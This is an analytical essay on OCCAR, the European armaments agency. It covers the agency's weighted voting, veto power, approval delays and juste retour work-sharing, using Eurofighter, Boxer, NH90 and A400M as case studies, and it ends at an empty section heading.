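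### What OCCAR's members can decide by weighted vote

Unanimity is the default under Article 18 of the Convention, and Annex IV lists the decisions that are exempt. Most of these decisions require a reinforced qualified majority, under which a proposal fails if ten or more votes oppose it. Members need only a simple majority of the votes to create or dissolve a committee.

The Board extended the list in June 2014. The table compares the original annex, which the UK Government published with the Convention, to the current version, which comes from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors modifying Annex IV to the Convention* (2025).

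| Decision | 1998 list | List in force since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a new member | Reinforced majority | Reinforced majority |
| OCCAR's rules and regulations | Reinforced majority | Reinforced majority |
| Organisation of the agency | Reinforced majority | Reinforced majority |
| Appointing the director | Reinforced majority | Reinforced majority |
| Appointing the deputy director | Unanimity | Reinforced majority |
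| Assigning a programme to OCCAR | Unanimity | Reinforced majority |
| Agreements with non-members and other organisations | Unanimity | Reinforced majority |
| Creating or dissolving committees | Simple majority | Simple majority |

Under the 1998 list, a member could veto a programme it was not part of. In June 2007 the Board accepted ESSOR, a project to develop secure software-based radios for Finland, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The representatives of Belgium, Germany and Britain also signed the decision, which appears in the Finnish treaty series on Finlex, *Suomen säädöskokoelman sopimussarja* (2008). Today Germany or Britain could still stop such a programme alone, but Belgium could not.

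The new list also covers agreements that let non-members into a programme. When Lithuania joined the Boxer armoured vehicle programme, all six members consented, according to Defence Blog. Under the current rule, the consent of five would be enough if the member that did not consent was Spain or Belgium.

The annual budget, the accounts and the choice of auditors are not on the list, so they still need unanimity. If the members disagree about which procedure applies, the annex requires them to decide unanimously. A small member could therefore try to recover its veto by disputing whether a proposal is on the list.

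The annex also names no procedure for deciding how many votes a new member gets. It leaves the number to the existing members, which on a literal reading means they must agree unanimously. Belgium could not have kept the Netherlands out by itself, but on that reading it could have refused to give the Dutch as many votes as Belgium has.

Only a unanimous decision by ministers can change the list. The original annex also invited the members to re-examine their voting rules after three years, but the 2014 version dropped that clause. The Dutch explanatory memorandum from the Tweede Kamer describes the clause as an addition, but the treaty texts show that it was removed.

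### What the votes are worth

Ten opposing votes defeat a proposal under the reinforced majority, so each founder has a veto, but Spain, with eight votes, does not. Any two of the smaller members can block a proposal together, although Belgium and the Netherlands will have exactly ten votes between them. If the Netherlands had received four votes, it would have needed Spain's support to block a proposal without a founder.

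The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is a standard measure of voting power. A member's vote is decisive if a proposal passes with its support and fails without it. The index is the member's share of all the cases in which someone's vote is decisive.

With six members, a proposal can pass in only three ways: all six support it, all but Spain do, or all but Belgium do. Each founder is decisive in all three cases, while Spain and Belgium are each decisive only when the other is opposed. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 + 1 = 14 decisive votes, 3 for each founder and 1 each for Spain and Belgium.

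With seven members, a proposal passes if everyone supports it or if only one of the three smaller members opposes it, which gives four winning combinations. Each of the four founders is decisive in all four. Each smaller member is decisive in the two where another smaller member is opposed. The total number of decisive votes is 4 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 22.

The table gives the results, along with those for the simple majority on committees.

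| Member | Votes | Reinforced majority, six members | Reinforced majority, seven members | Committees, six members | Committees, seven members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder | 10 | 3/14 | 4/22 | 1/5 | 4/22 |
| Spain | 8 | 1/14 | 2/22 | 1/5 | 2/22 |
| Belgium | 5 | 1/14 | 2/22 | 0 | 2/22 |
| Netherlands | 5 | – | 2/22 | – | 2/22 |

Spain's three extra votes therefore give it no more power than Belgium under the reinforced majority. On committees, the extra votes help Spain while OCCAR has six members. A majority is now 27 of 53 votes, which two founders can reach with Spain but not with Belgium, and Belgium's votes never affect the result. Once the Netherlands joins, a majority will be 30 of 58 votes. Two founders will then need any two of the three smaller members, so Spain's extra votes will give it no advantage over Belgium on committees either.

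Belgium's experience also shows that a state's number of votes can be a poor measure of its power. Belgium joined in 2003 and was the only small member until Spain joined in 2005. During those two years, its five votes could not have changed the result of any reinforced vote. Each new small member gives the existing ones another possible ally, so Belgium will gain power when the Netherlands joins, even though its share of the votes will fall.

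The Dutch government told parliament that it was content with five votes because the weights broadly match the size of each country's defence industry. Each state's contribution to the agency's overheads also depends on its votes, so Spain presumably pays more than Belgium even though both have the same ability to block decisions.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for governments that usually negotiate until they agree. It is better at showing which votes can matter than at predicting results. A different calculation shows what the reinforced majority does for the organisation as a whole. Suppose each member supports 90 per cent of proposals, independently of the others:

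| Members | Proposals passed under unanimity | Proposals passed under the reinforced majority |
|---|---|---|
| Four founders | 66% | 66% |
| Six members | 53% | 65% |
| Seven members | 48% | 64% |

On these assumptions, the weights mainly allow OCCAR to admit small members without making decisions much harder. They do not reduce the risk of a veto by a founder.

### Who votes on a programme

The weights do not apply to decisions within a programme, which only the participating states can make. Annex IV leaves the procedure for these decisions to a separate agreement for each programme. The participants must take account of the Board's guidelines when they write that agreement.

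According to the ESSOR papers, OCCAR's letter of offer to Finland created a programme board and a programme committee to manage the project. Finland then had to negotiate the detailed rules with the other participating states in an agreement called a Programme Decision. Signing it would legally bind Finland to the same extent as the participants that belonged to OCCAR. The European Defence Agency could attend as an observer.

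OCCAR offered Slovenia similar terms for the Boxer, including a representative on the programme's committee or board. In both cases the Programme Decision falls under Article 38, which can require a non-member's consent. A non-member can therefore have more power over its own programme than Belgium, a member, has over OCCAR's general rules.

The programme's managers work within limits that the participants set. In a presentation about OCCAR, Alonzi said the programme divisions operate under a mandate from the nations, which comes from documents such as the memorandum of understanding and the Programme Decision. Under the rules attached to Finland's ESSOR agreement, for example, OCCAR needs the participating states' written approval before it agrees a licence to use a third party's information. It also needs their consent before it commits to paying for such information, or for technical knowledge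 that a contractor already had.

Early experience with COBRA, the artillery-locating radar, suggests that moving a programme to OCCAR did not remove national vetoes. Racal Electronics, a shareholder in the radar's prime contractor, told a British parliamentary inquiry in 1999 that decisions still required consensus among the three participating states. It had also noticed larger national delegations at project meetings, according to the Defence Committee's *Select Committee on Defence First Report*. This is one company's account, from before OCCAR had legal personality, but it is consistent with the Convention, which allows participants to keep unanimity.

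### Waiting for the last approval

Under unanimity, a decision takes as long as the slowest government takes to approve it. Suppose four states review a contract independently and each takes 40 days on average to approve it. Their approval times follow an exponential distribution, so many approvals come quickly but a few take very long.

With four approvals outstanding, the first arrives after 40/4 = 10 days on average. The second takes another 40/3 = 13.3 days, the third another 40/2 = 20, and the last another 40. The total is:

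10 + 13.3 + 20 + 40 = 83.3 days

The partners therefore wait about twice as long as a single state would take. If three approvals were enough, they would wait 43 days on average. The chance that all four states finish within 40 days is 16 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for at least three of them. Each additional state lengthens the wait, but by less than the one before. Six states would need 98 days on average, and seven would need 104.

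These figures depend on the assumptions. If every state took exactly 40 days, unanimity would cause no extra delay. Approval times may also be related. If all the governments were waiting for the same test result, for example, the last approval would come sooner after the first. A government might also delay on purpose to get a better deal. The National Audit Office found that Eurofighter's partners could struggle to decide within 40 working days, but its findings cannot show which of these explanations matters most.

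Judging by OCCAR's own records, the formal vote often seems to be a quick part of the process. The ESSOR states asked the Board to accept their programme on 25 May 2007, and all six members had signed by 5 June. Finland's participation, however, took almost a year to settle after OCCAR sent its offer on 17 July 2007. The Finnish parliament gave its approval in June 2008, and the agreement took full effect on 3 July.

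The change to Annex IV was even slower. All the members' representatives supported the new list when the Board adopted it in June 2014, but every member then had to notify France of its acceptance. The list was still not in force when Britain laid it before Parliament in October 2015, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors modifying Annex IV to the Convention* (2015). The two-page change took effect on 15 March 2017, 33 months after the Board adopted it.

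Majority voting on the Board would not have prevented either delay, because both came from national procedures. It would help only if the members also agreed that some decisions no longer needed separate national approval.

### The case for each rule

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic analysis of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They considered which voting rule people would choose before knowing what decisions would come up. In their model, each rule has two kinds of cost.

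External costs are the losses people suffer when others make a decision against their wishes. These costs fall as the voting rule requires more agreement, and they reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can block a harmful proposal. Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. They rise with the level of agreement required, and they rise fastest near unanimity, when each voter knows that the others cannot proceed without them. The best rule minimises the sum of the two. It varies with the kind of decision, and a simple majority has no special status.

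Suppose an upgrade is worth €100 million to each of three partners but would leave a fourth €400 million worse off. The three could approve it by majority vote, even though the group as a whole would lose €100 million. If the vote had to be unanimous, the fourth partner could block it.

If the fourth partner would lose only €60 million, the upgrade is clearly worthwhile for the group, and under unanimity the other three can pay the fourth to agree. Any payment between €60 million and €300 million leaves nobody worse off, so the fourth state has a reason to hold out for much more than its actual loss, a problem called hold-up. The partners could spend months arguing about the payment, or fail to agree and lose the upgrade.

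OCCAR's list fits the analysis fairly well. A member that loses a vote on the director or the staff rules usually suffers little, so the members can save time by giving up some vetoes. Assigning a programme to OCCAR also has little effect on the states that stay out of it, apart from a possible rise in overheads. A vote to spend a state's money on a weapon could harm that state far more, and the Convention gives that decision to the states that pay.

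The strongest practical argument for unanimity is that the board of an armaments agency has no money of its own. Each government needs funds from its parliament, which does not have to provide them just because other defence ministries voted for a contract. If an outvoted state refused to pay, the others would have to cover its share or reduce the programme. Requiring every state's approval helps confirm that the money is available before the agency signs.

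Parliaments may have to approve legal terms as well as funding. Finland's government could not accept OCCAR's rules on immunity, arbitration and liability until it had met Finland's constitutional requirements. Most of the other participants were OCCAR members and had already accepted the Convention, but they could not have waived these requirements for Finland.

A state can still change its plans after a unanimous start. Germany was a full partner in COBRA when it cut its order in 1993.

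The case for majority voting is strongest when a programme has many partners or needs frequent decisions. More partners mean longer waits and more opportunities for one of them to withhold agreement until it wins concessions. Some British companies worried about this in 1999, as OCCAR prepared to admit the Netherlands and Belgium. Vickers, which made armoured vehicles, told the Defence Committee that a broader OCCAR would be less focused and accountable. The committee recommended admitting no further members until OCCAR had worked effectively for several years.

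States can also give larger contributors more votes, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did by linking votes to investment. This makes it harder for a minor partner to obstruct a project that others mostly pay for, but it gives small states less reason to join.

The disagreement depends partly on whether governments can commit money in advance. If they can, a majority could safely decide how to spend it within an agreed total, because no state would face an unexpected bill. If each payment needs a new political decision at home, a majority vote on the board achieves little. Programme agreements fall in between, since they are legally binding but usually cover only one phase.

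### What happens without a decision

The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the states reach no decision. When they are considering a new weapon, there is no contract yet, so a veto stops the project. Once a contract is running, it normally continues until someone changes it, so a veto on changing or ending it keeps the project going.

When a decision must be unanimous, who benefits from the rule depends on what happens if the states don't agree. Suppose one state's company is making an expensive component, and its three partners want to replace it with a cheaper design. If the existing contract continues by default, the first state can protect its company by refusing to agree to the change. If the contract expires unless all four states renew it, any of the other three can end the company's work by refusing to renew.

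The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf made a related argument about the European Community in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). When governments fail to agree on a new common policy, each can usually act alone, but when they fail to agree on changing an existing one, it stays in force even if most of them now dislike it. Unanimity therefore favours whoever benefits from existing arrangements.

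Joint weapons programmes have the same problem, although a state that dislikes the existing arrangements can also leave. If leaving would cost it more than staying, as Britain found with the Long Range TRIGAT missile, its partners have less reason to offer concessions.

The designers of a programme can choose the fallback for each stage. Separate agreements for development and production give every state a chance to stop before the most expensive part begins. But they leave the contractor unsure whether there will be any orders, and each new phase creates a deadline at which one government can hold up the others. Britain found funding for GCAP in 2026 only on the day the cash was due to run out, and until then its partners faced the possibility that work would stop.

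OCCAR's rules include some fallbacks to avoid deadlock. The participating states can choose which country's law applies to a contract. If they express no preference, OCCAR can choose, and it usually takes the law of the country where the programme division is based. Failing that, the law of the contractor's home country can apply.

Disputes between members about the Convention go to arbitration if consultation fails and one side requests it. Each side names an arbitrator, and if those two have not chosen a chair within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so. The tribunal decides by majority and can rule even if a state refuses to defend its case. The Board must approve the budget every year, but the Convention sets no fallback if the members cannot agree.

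### Ways to soften unanimity

States can reduce the delay without giving up their vetoes. Under the silence procedure that NATO uses for routine business, a government that does not reply by the deadline is counted as consenting. In the earlier example, four governments took an average of 83 days to approve a contract. Under this procedure, with a 40-day limit, they would approve it by day 40 unless one of them objected.

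However, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one government had not finished its review by then. That government would have to let the proposal through or object as a precaution. Silence procedures are therefore less suitable for large contracts, for which governments must also obtain money from their parliaments.

Delegated spending limits reduce the number of decisions that need unanimity. The states agree on a budget and let the agency's head or a committee approve contracts and changes up to a certain value. On the assumptions above, ten contract changes made one after another, each needing four approvals, would involve about 833 days of waiting. If the states approved a limit that covered all ten, there would be only one wait.

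The Convention allows OCCAR's Board to delegate in this way, but choosing the limit is difficult. If it is too low, the states still have to approve every significant change, but if it is too high, many small increases can add up to a large bill before any state can veto them.

Governments can also begin work before their national procedures are complete. While Finland was waiting for its parliament, it provisionally applied most of OCCAR's rules to ESSOR, but not those on immunity, arbitration and liability. Slovenia's Boxer agreement has a similar provision, which endorsed the decisions Slovenia's representative had made in the programme before the agreement entered into force. Starting early saves time, but the partners risk a parliament refusing approval after work has begun.

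The last device is the opt-out, which removes a state from the decision. OCCAR's members use it whenever they stay out of a programme. On the same assumptions, approval would take 60 days for a programme with two participants, compared with 98 if all six members had to agree. States that own their equipment separately can also opt out of a single upgrade, as Eurofighter's other partners did when Britain paid for its own changes to the first batch of Typhoons.

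## Rules for sharing out the work

If the participating states have promised each other fixed shares of the work, their agency may be unable to hire the best supplier, even if its board votes quickly. The agency has to divide its contracts among countries to match those shares as well as get a good price. It cannot easily move a component from a slow company to a better one abroad, because the first company's government would lose some of the work it joined the programme to get. Majority voting on the board would not remove this limit if the shares are written into a memorandum that every state has signed.

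### How *juste retour* works

Under *juste retour*, French for "fair return", each state's companies receive work in proportion to what the state pays. The Dutch call this "cost share is work share", and an explanatory memorandum from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, describes it as the usual principle in international weapons programmes.

Each state declares how many units it plans to buy, and its percentage of the total sets its share of both the cost and the work. The partners then divide the weapon into work packages and assign them so that each state's industry gets its percentage. Suppliers compete only after that, and usually only against others in the country that holds the package.

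Suppose three states plan to buy 200, 120 and 80 aircraft, and the work is worth €20 billion. Their shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so companies in the state with the smallest order must receive €4 billion of work. If the partners have assigned the wings to that state, a company elsewhere that could build them for less cannot take over until the partners find other work of equal value for that state.

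The head of British defence procurement told members of parliament that the four Eurofighter nations had split nearly every box of "biscuit tin size or above" in proportion to their orders, to the first decimal place. He called this hugely inefficient, according to the Select Committee on Defence's *First Report*.

The partners also have to agree on how to measure work. On the EH101 helicopter, Britain and Italy divided it mainly by hours of labour rather than cost, because Italy wanted the programme for its industry. The National Audit Office found that the partners on Tornado and Eurofighter had to renegotiate shares and reassign packages when orders or exchange rates changed.

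According to the auditors, these practices raise costs because partners split work packages artificially and give them to companies that are not the cheapest, and because they build several production lines where one would be enough. However, separate lines do not always make weapons more expensive. For the first phase of the Multiple Launch Rocket System, the United States had its own line and four European nations shared another. Unit costs were similar at first, with launchers cheaper in Europe and rockets cheaper in America. The Americans then sold over 200 launchers to other countries, while the Europeans sold none. The auditors linked this difference partly to the greater economies of scale on the American line.

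### The incentive to overstate orders

Because shares depend on declared orders, a government can claim more work by declaring a larger order than it expects to place. Suppose three states each want 100 aircraft at €50 million apiece, but one declares 150. Its share rises from 33 to 43 per cent. If it later cuts its order to 100 but keeps its work packages, its companies do €6.4 billion of the €15 billion of production work, while the government pays €5 billion. The extra €1.4 billion is work that the other two states' companies would have done.

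Two checks discourage states from overstating their orders to win more work. A state that declares a larger order also pays a larger share of development costs, though a government that mainly wants work for its industry may be happy to do so. The partners can also recalculate the shares after a state cuts its order, as they did on Tornado. But by then companies may have built factories and trained staff for their work packages, and moving the work would take time and money.

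Eurofighter's partners ordered far fewer aircraft than they had planned. The table gives each state's number and its percentage of the total.

| State | Original plan | Plan for production, late 1990s | Taken from the first three production contracts, 1998–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 250 (32.7%) | 232 (37.4%) | 160 (33.9%) |
| Germany | 250 (32.7%) | 180 (29.0%) | 143 (30.3%) |
| Italy | 165 (21.6%) | 121 (19.5%) | 96 (20.3%) |
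| Spain | 100 (13.1%) | 87 (14.0%) | 73 (15.5%) |
| Total | 765 | 620 | 472 |

Britain cut its planned purchase by less than its partners did before production began, so its share of the work rose from 33 per cent in development to 37.4 per cent in production. By the 2009 contract it had cut another 72 aircraft, more than any partner over the same period, which brought its share of the aircraft back to about a third.

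Germany is the clearest example of this incentive. In the mid-1990s it planned to buy only 140 aircraft, which would have given it 24 per cent of the work once the others had made their own cuts. After negotiating with its partners, it raised the number to 180 and received 29 per cent. It then took 143 aircraft from the first three contracts, close to the 140 it had planned before the negotiations.

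The rule gave each government a reason to declare a high number of aircraft early and admit to a lower one late, and an agency that plans its factories around such numbers will probably build too much capacity. This does not prove that Germany or any other partner overstated its needs on purpose. The original plans date from the Cold War, defence budgets fell after it ended, and Germany, Italy and Spain have all ordered more aircraft since 2009.

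### OCCAR's alternative

OCCAR's founders tried to stop tying a company's share of the work on a weapon to its government's order for that weapon. In Article 5 of the Convention, published by the UK Government, the members renounce calculating *juste retour* programme by programme and aim instead for an overall balance across programmes and years. Annual progress reports on each programme are meant to keep this transparent.

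Article 24 makes competition the norm for main contracts and subcontracts. Under Article 25, OCCAR should generally choose the most competitive offer, regardless of what each state has contributed. It must advertise the work and publish its selection criteria before bidding begins.

A global balance reduces the benefit of overstating an order, because ordering more of one weapon no longer entitles a state to a larger share of the work on it. Some benefit remains, since the state's total payments still affect how much work it can expect over time.

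The Convention also allows OCCAR to share out work in other ways. OCCAR can restrict a competition to companies in the participating states if this meets security requirements or strengthens European industry. In *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, the Dutch foreign minister, van Aartsen (2001), told parliament that participants would naturally expect a reasonable share of the work. OCCAR could provide this by limiting bidding to some of its members and issuing special guidelines that bidders had to meet.

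### When the Board could step in

For the first three years after the Convention took effect in January 2001, Annex III set two triggers for action by the Board of Supervisors:

- a state's companies had received orders worth less than 66 per cent of its contribution to a programme, or to one phase or sub-assembly of it
- there was an overall imbalance of more than 4 per cent across all programmes

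In either case, the Board was to take "appropriate actions" to restore the balance.

Suppose OCCAR runs a missile programme and a vehicle programme, each worth €1 billion. One state pays €300 million towards the missile and €200 million towards the vehicle.

| Case | Missile work | Vehicle work | Total work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Juste retour* | €300m | €200m | €500m | Exact match in each programme |
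| Global balance, no trigger | €210m (70%) | €280m (140%) | €490m | The vehicle makes up for the missile |
| Global balance, trigger | €180m (60%) | €320m (160%) | €500m | The Board must act on the missile |

In the last case, the state has received exactly as much work as it paid for, but the Board would still have to act because the missile work is below the €198 million floor. The founders therefore kept a loose form of *juste retour* within each programme, and even within parts of a programme, during the transition.

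The 4 per cent trigger is harder to apply because the annex does not define the imbalance. The state in this example could be €80 million short before the Board had to act if the trigger means 4 per cent of all OCCAR work, but only €20 million short if it means 4 per cent of the state's own contributions. The annex left such details to the Board. In March 2001, after the Convention had taken effect, the National Audit Office reported that the members had not yet agreed how to calculate the balance or correct it. That November, the Dutch government said the members still had to decide how far down the chain of subcontractors to count.

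Annex III no longer applies. In 2026 the Dutch government described the current system without giving any numerical threshold. A member unhappy with its balance can raise the matter with the Board, which considers whether to act. In exceptional circumstances, the Board can require a prime contractor to hire subcontractors from a particular state.

The voting rule makes this remedy less certain. In its 2001 answers, the Dutch government said that the Board would have to agree unanimously that the balance was disturbed. A member whose companies had received more than their share could therefore block a finding that might take work away from them. The member with too little work could respond by withholding its consent to OCCAR's annual budget, which also requires unanimity, but that would disrupt every programme over one country's share of the work.

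### What happened in practice

All the programmes OCCAR was managing in 2001 had kept the terms of their earlier memoranda, so new projects were the first that the new rule could affect.

The Boxer armoured vehicle entered OCCAR in December 1999, at the start of its development, and the National Audit Office then saw it as an early chance to test the organisation. Although OCCAR had renounced *juste retour*, Germany and the Netherlands applied it to Boxer by agreeing in advance that each was entitled to work in proportion to the value of the vehicles it bought. On the first Dutch order, for 200 vehicles, the manufacturer ARTEC eventually compensated Dutch industry for more than 100 per cent of the initial contract value, with suppliers including a foundry and a maker of fasteners.

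Boxer is an imperfect test because the Netherlands was a partner, not a member. OCCAR compiles no balance reports for partners, so the Dutch had no assurance that work on another programme would make up for a shortfall on Boxer. An agreement covering Boxer alone was the obvious way to protect their companies. Dutch companies also receive work in proportion to Dutch payments on HYDIS and E-NACSOS, the two newer projects the Netherlands has joined, but the European Commission chooses the companies for EU-funded projects like these.

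The balance reports for members would be better evidence, but they are confidential. The Dutch government says this is because they contain commercially sensitive information and because secrecy helps to keep competition fair. It has offered to ask the other members whether it can share some figures with parliament in confidence. For now, outsiders cannot check whether the global balance has evened out, or whether the Board has ever had to correct it.

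Public information suggests that competition for OCCAR contracts is limited. OCCAR mainly considers suppliers from its member states and from other countries in the programme. Large, established manufacturers usually become prime contractors, and OCCAR sometimes appoints them without a competition. It then requires them to use as much competition as possible when choosing subcontractors.

### The Dutch objections

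The Netherlands has many component suppliers but few companies that make complete weapons, so its parliament paid close attention to who would choose the subcontractors. In June 2001, the parties set out their objections in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2001).

The liberal VVD feared that the Netherlands would lose out because prime contractors pick their own suppliers, and it suspected that OCCAR was reserved for the large states. The Christian Democrats asked what guarantees the Dutch had and whether some form of *juste retour* could be kept. Labour asked how small states could be compensated if they joined fewer projects. GroenLinks, the green party, supported the global balance provided that OCCAR had enough projects for gains and losses to even out and that governments stopped demanding exceptions.

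In its November reply, the government offered no guarantees, saying they would not fit with competition. Competitiveness would come first in awarding contracts, and the distribution of work between countries would be a secondary factor. The government pointed out that prime contractors also chose their own suppliers under *juste retour*. But it predicted that the global balance would eventually have a similar effect to *juste retour*, without distorting competition. This prediction is difficult to reconcile with the lack of guarantees, because if companies win work only by being competitive, a state with weak companies may never get back what it pays.

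The foundation that represented Dutch defence suppliers worried that its members would get less work than under the old rule, but accepted that OCCAR could run projects more efficiently.

The 2026 memorandum links the suspension of the bill to the parties' doubts, but the government's letter of October 2002, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (Tweede Kamer, 2002), was less direct. It said that the government wanted more countries to join OCCAR and did not yet know clearly what Dutch industry thought.

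OCCAR membership carries a risk for Dutch suppliers. When the defence ministry spends €5 million or more abroad, Dutch policy normally obliges the foreign supplier to place work with Dutch companies or share knowledge with them, but this policy does not apply to purchases through OCCAR. The government has offered to discuss the results of membership with parliament, perhaps after five years.

### What a guarantee is worth

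The case against *juste retour* is that governments pay more for the same weapon. The rule raises costs because it stops an agency from choosing the cheapest supplier and from concentrating production in one place. However, the consultants' estimate of lost economies of scale rests on few direct comparisons and also reflects problems other than work share.

The argument for guaranteeing each state a share of the work is that some states would otherwise stay out. The National Audit Office accepted that restrictive work-sharing had often been necessary to reach agreement, although it thought the resulting complexity might also have caused some promising projects to fail. The Netherlands joined Boxer with a guaranteed share of the work, but put off joining OCCAR for more than twenty years, partly because membership came without such a guarantee.

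Guaranteeing a state work can save its partners money if the state would otherwise leave. Suppose three states split a development bill of €9 billion equally, paying €3 billion each. If one left, the other two would pay €4.5 billion each. They would pay less by accepting *juste retour* to keep the third state, as long as the rule raised the total bill by less than 50 per cent. With four equal partners, the limit would be 33 per cent. These limits are only a rough guide because they ignore production, where a departing state would also take its orders with it. They also assume that the state really would leave, but a government that intends to stay anyway has every reason to say that it needs guaranteed work.

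Partners can also offer a weaker guarantee. For a guided version of the rocket launcher, they agreed in principle on a "broadly equitable" division of production, subject to value for money. OCCAR also compromised, with a transitional floor of 66 per cent. A state that paid €300 million could expect the Board to step in if its companies received less than €198 million of work. OCCAR could place the other €102 million wherever the bids were best.

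## Keeping governments and contractors apart

A government that has secured work for a company at home wants a low price and prompt delivery, but it also wants the factory to stay busy. Putting an agency between ministries and industry should stop concern for the factory from undermining the government's interests as a customer. The agency should then be industry's only customer and deal with a single supplier.

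### What separation should achieve

The main practical benefit is that everyone knows who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a prime contractor has promised a radar for €500 million by a fixed date. One ministry asks a supplier in its own country for an extra function, the supplier agrees, and the radar arrives late. The prime contractor can blame a customer for the delay, and the other states may pay for a change they never approved. If all changes have to go through the agency, it can find out what each one will cost before work starts.

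The type of contract determines who pays for overruns. Under a cost-plus contract, the customer pays the contractor's actual costs plus a fee and so bears the risk, whereas under a fixed-price contract the contractor bears it. According to a CBS News report that used the A400M transport aircraft as an example, buyers normally use fixed prices for products already in steady production and cost-plus for development. Article 28 of the OCCAR Convention, as published by the UK Government, goes further and calls for firm or fixed prices "wherever possible", with no exception for development.

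The Convention does more to keep governments and contractors apart on OCCAR's side than on the companies' side. OCCAR's staff promise not to take instructions from any government, but companies make no such promise, and a minister can still call the head of a national supplier.

### Consortia that mirror the states

NETMA buys the Typhoon from Eurofighter GmbH and its engines from a second consortium, Eurojet. In 2011 each consortium had one member company from every participating state. BAE Systems, Italy's Alenia Aeronautica and the German and Spanish arms of Cassidian made up Eurofighter, while Rolls-Royce, MTU, Avio and ITP made up Eurojet. Panavia, the consortium behind the Tornado, played the same role for Germany, Italy and Britain.

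NETMA formally has a single supplier for each main product, but the National Audit Office pointed out that industry had replicated the governments' arrangements. Once four ministries have agreed on an upgrade, four companies must organise the work. Each company also deals separately with its own ministry. BAE Systems, for example, sells to NETMA through the consortium, but since 2009 it has also maintained British Typhoons under a separate contract with the British ministry.

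The states initially carried much of the financial risk. In February 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the main development contracts were not generally fixed-price (Hansard, 1995). The partners had agreed in 1992 to reorganise the programme. Andrzej Jeziorski reported that the resulting contract had tighter prices and tied payments to milestones. For production, NETMA and the two consortia first agreed maximum prices. In 1998 they converted these into fixed-price orders for 148 aircraft and 363 engines, worth about DM14 billion, according to Flight International.

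A fixed price protects the customer from later overruns, but it may still be too high. Nobody else can bid to build a Typhoon, so the British part of the price is negotiated under long-standing agreements that let companies recover their overheads. Suppose a factory has overheads of £100 million a year and does 2 million hours of work, so it adds £50 to the price of each hour. If the air force retires another aircraft and the factory loses 500,000 hours of work, the same overheads add £67 to each remaining hour, and Typhoon becomes more expensive even though the aircraft is unchanged.

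In 2010 the British ministry retired the Harrier and decided to halve the Tornado fleet. It forecast that industry's hourly labour charge would rise by 19 per cent by 2014 unless companies cut their overheads.

Information about costs is also divided by country. Each state audits the prices of its own companies, so NETMA depends on four national authorities to judge what the aircraft should cost. Even the prime contractor may not have all the cost information. In 2005 the published British figure for producing one Typhoon rose from £49.1 million to £64.8 million. Lake reported that Eurofighter GmbH did not recognise the new figure and filed a freedom of information request to find out where it came from. The company understood that officials had added charges for money it had not received.

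NETMA's power to enforce a contract depends on its terms, and the joint contract for spares had no penalties for late delivery. In 2008 the British ministry ordered spares to support a deployment to the Falkland Islands. By August 2010, 18 per cent had arrived late and 12 per cent had not arrived, and the air force was taking parts from other Typhoons.

The NH90 helicopter has a less symmetrical consortium. NHIndustries belongs to Airbus Helicopters (62.5 per cent), Leonardo (32.5 per cent) and the Dutch company Fokker (5 per cent), according to *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018), a report by France's national auditors, the Cour des comptes. NAHEMA, the agency that deals with NHIndustries, needs unanimity to act. When the naval version ran into development problems in the 2000s, France and Germany intervened directly with NHIndustries and suspended their payments for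 a time. The auditors thought only this intervention had resolved the problems. The episode suggests that an agency that needs unanimity may have to leave enforcement to the states with the most money at stake.

### Reforming the Eurofighter contracts

British auditors had criticised the Eurofighter structure well before production began. According to the journalist Douglas Barrie, the National Audit Office recommended in 1995 that a single company lead future joint programmes. His sources said the partners had discussed letting British Aerospace take over Eurofighter, but the partners kept the consortium.

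The four states later simplified their contracts instead. By 2011 they had agreed to merge their 12 joint support and upgrade contracts, 11 of them for support, into four. They also planned to write upgrade requirements in a standard format and in smaller increments, so that industry could respond faster. The British ministry wanted future upgrades to take half the time and cost half as much.

Fewer contracts mean fewer negotiations and fewer disputes about which contract covers a fault. But the merger left the states' vetoes and the four-company structure in place. According to Eurofighter, each partner company still looks after its own national customer under the joint contract for spares and repairs that runs to the end of 2026.

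### One company for the whole A400M

The states that bought the A400M tried a different approach, partly because of their experience with Eurofighter. In a 1997 statement of principles, they agreed to sign one contract with one manufacturer for both development and production, at the same price for every state. Governments would only check that the work followed the agreed principles. In France, an official report by Pierre Lelong recommended negotiating as an airline does when it buys aircraft.

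In May 2003, OCCAR signed the contract for 180 A400M aircraft with Airbus Military SL (AMSL). *Conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M* (Masseret and Gautier, 2009), an investigation for the French Senate, describes the arrangement as "eyes on, hands off". OCCAR would monitor progress and impose penalties for delay, while AMSL would run the programme and choose its suppliers and factories. In return, a state that withdrew would have to pay heavily.

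In practice, AMSL had less control than a prime contractor needs. It was created for this contract, and EADS, Airbus's parent company, owned 90 per cent of it. AMSL depended on Airbus's design offices and factories to do the work, but as an Airbus subsidiary it had to take orders from Airbus. The head of its predecessor company had objected to this arrangement and resigned in 2002. EADS brought its military transport business into Airbus only in December 2008, when the programme was already in serious trouble.

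The governments also intervened in the choice of engine. Airbus's managers initially preferred one from Pratt & Whitney Canada, but the governments wanted a European engine. The work went to Europrop International (EPI), a consortium of British, French, German and Spanish companies that at first had no leader. This was the Eurofighter-style arrangement that the states had avoided for the aircraft itself.

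AMSL's side asked to take the engine out of the main contract, so that the governments would buy it themselves and take responsibility for any delay. The governments refused because they wanted a single company to be responsible for everything. Masseret and Gautier thought the company should have demanded more time or money in exchange for accepting the governments' choice, but they found no proof that it had.

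It is also unclear how freely AMSL could choose its other suppliers. Masseret and Gautier found a work-allocation clause that closely resembled *juste retour*. A later, more positive report published by the French Assemblée nationale said that the A400M had not systematically followed that rule, because Airbus's sites in different countries had already specialised through its civil business.

### What OCCAR could see and enforce

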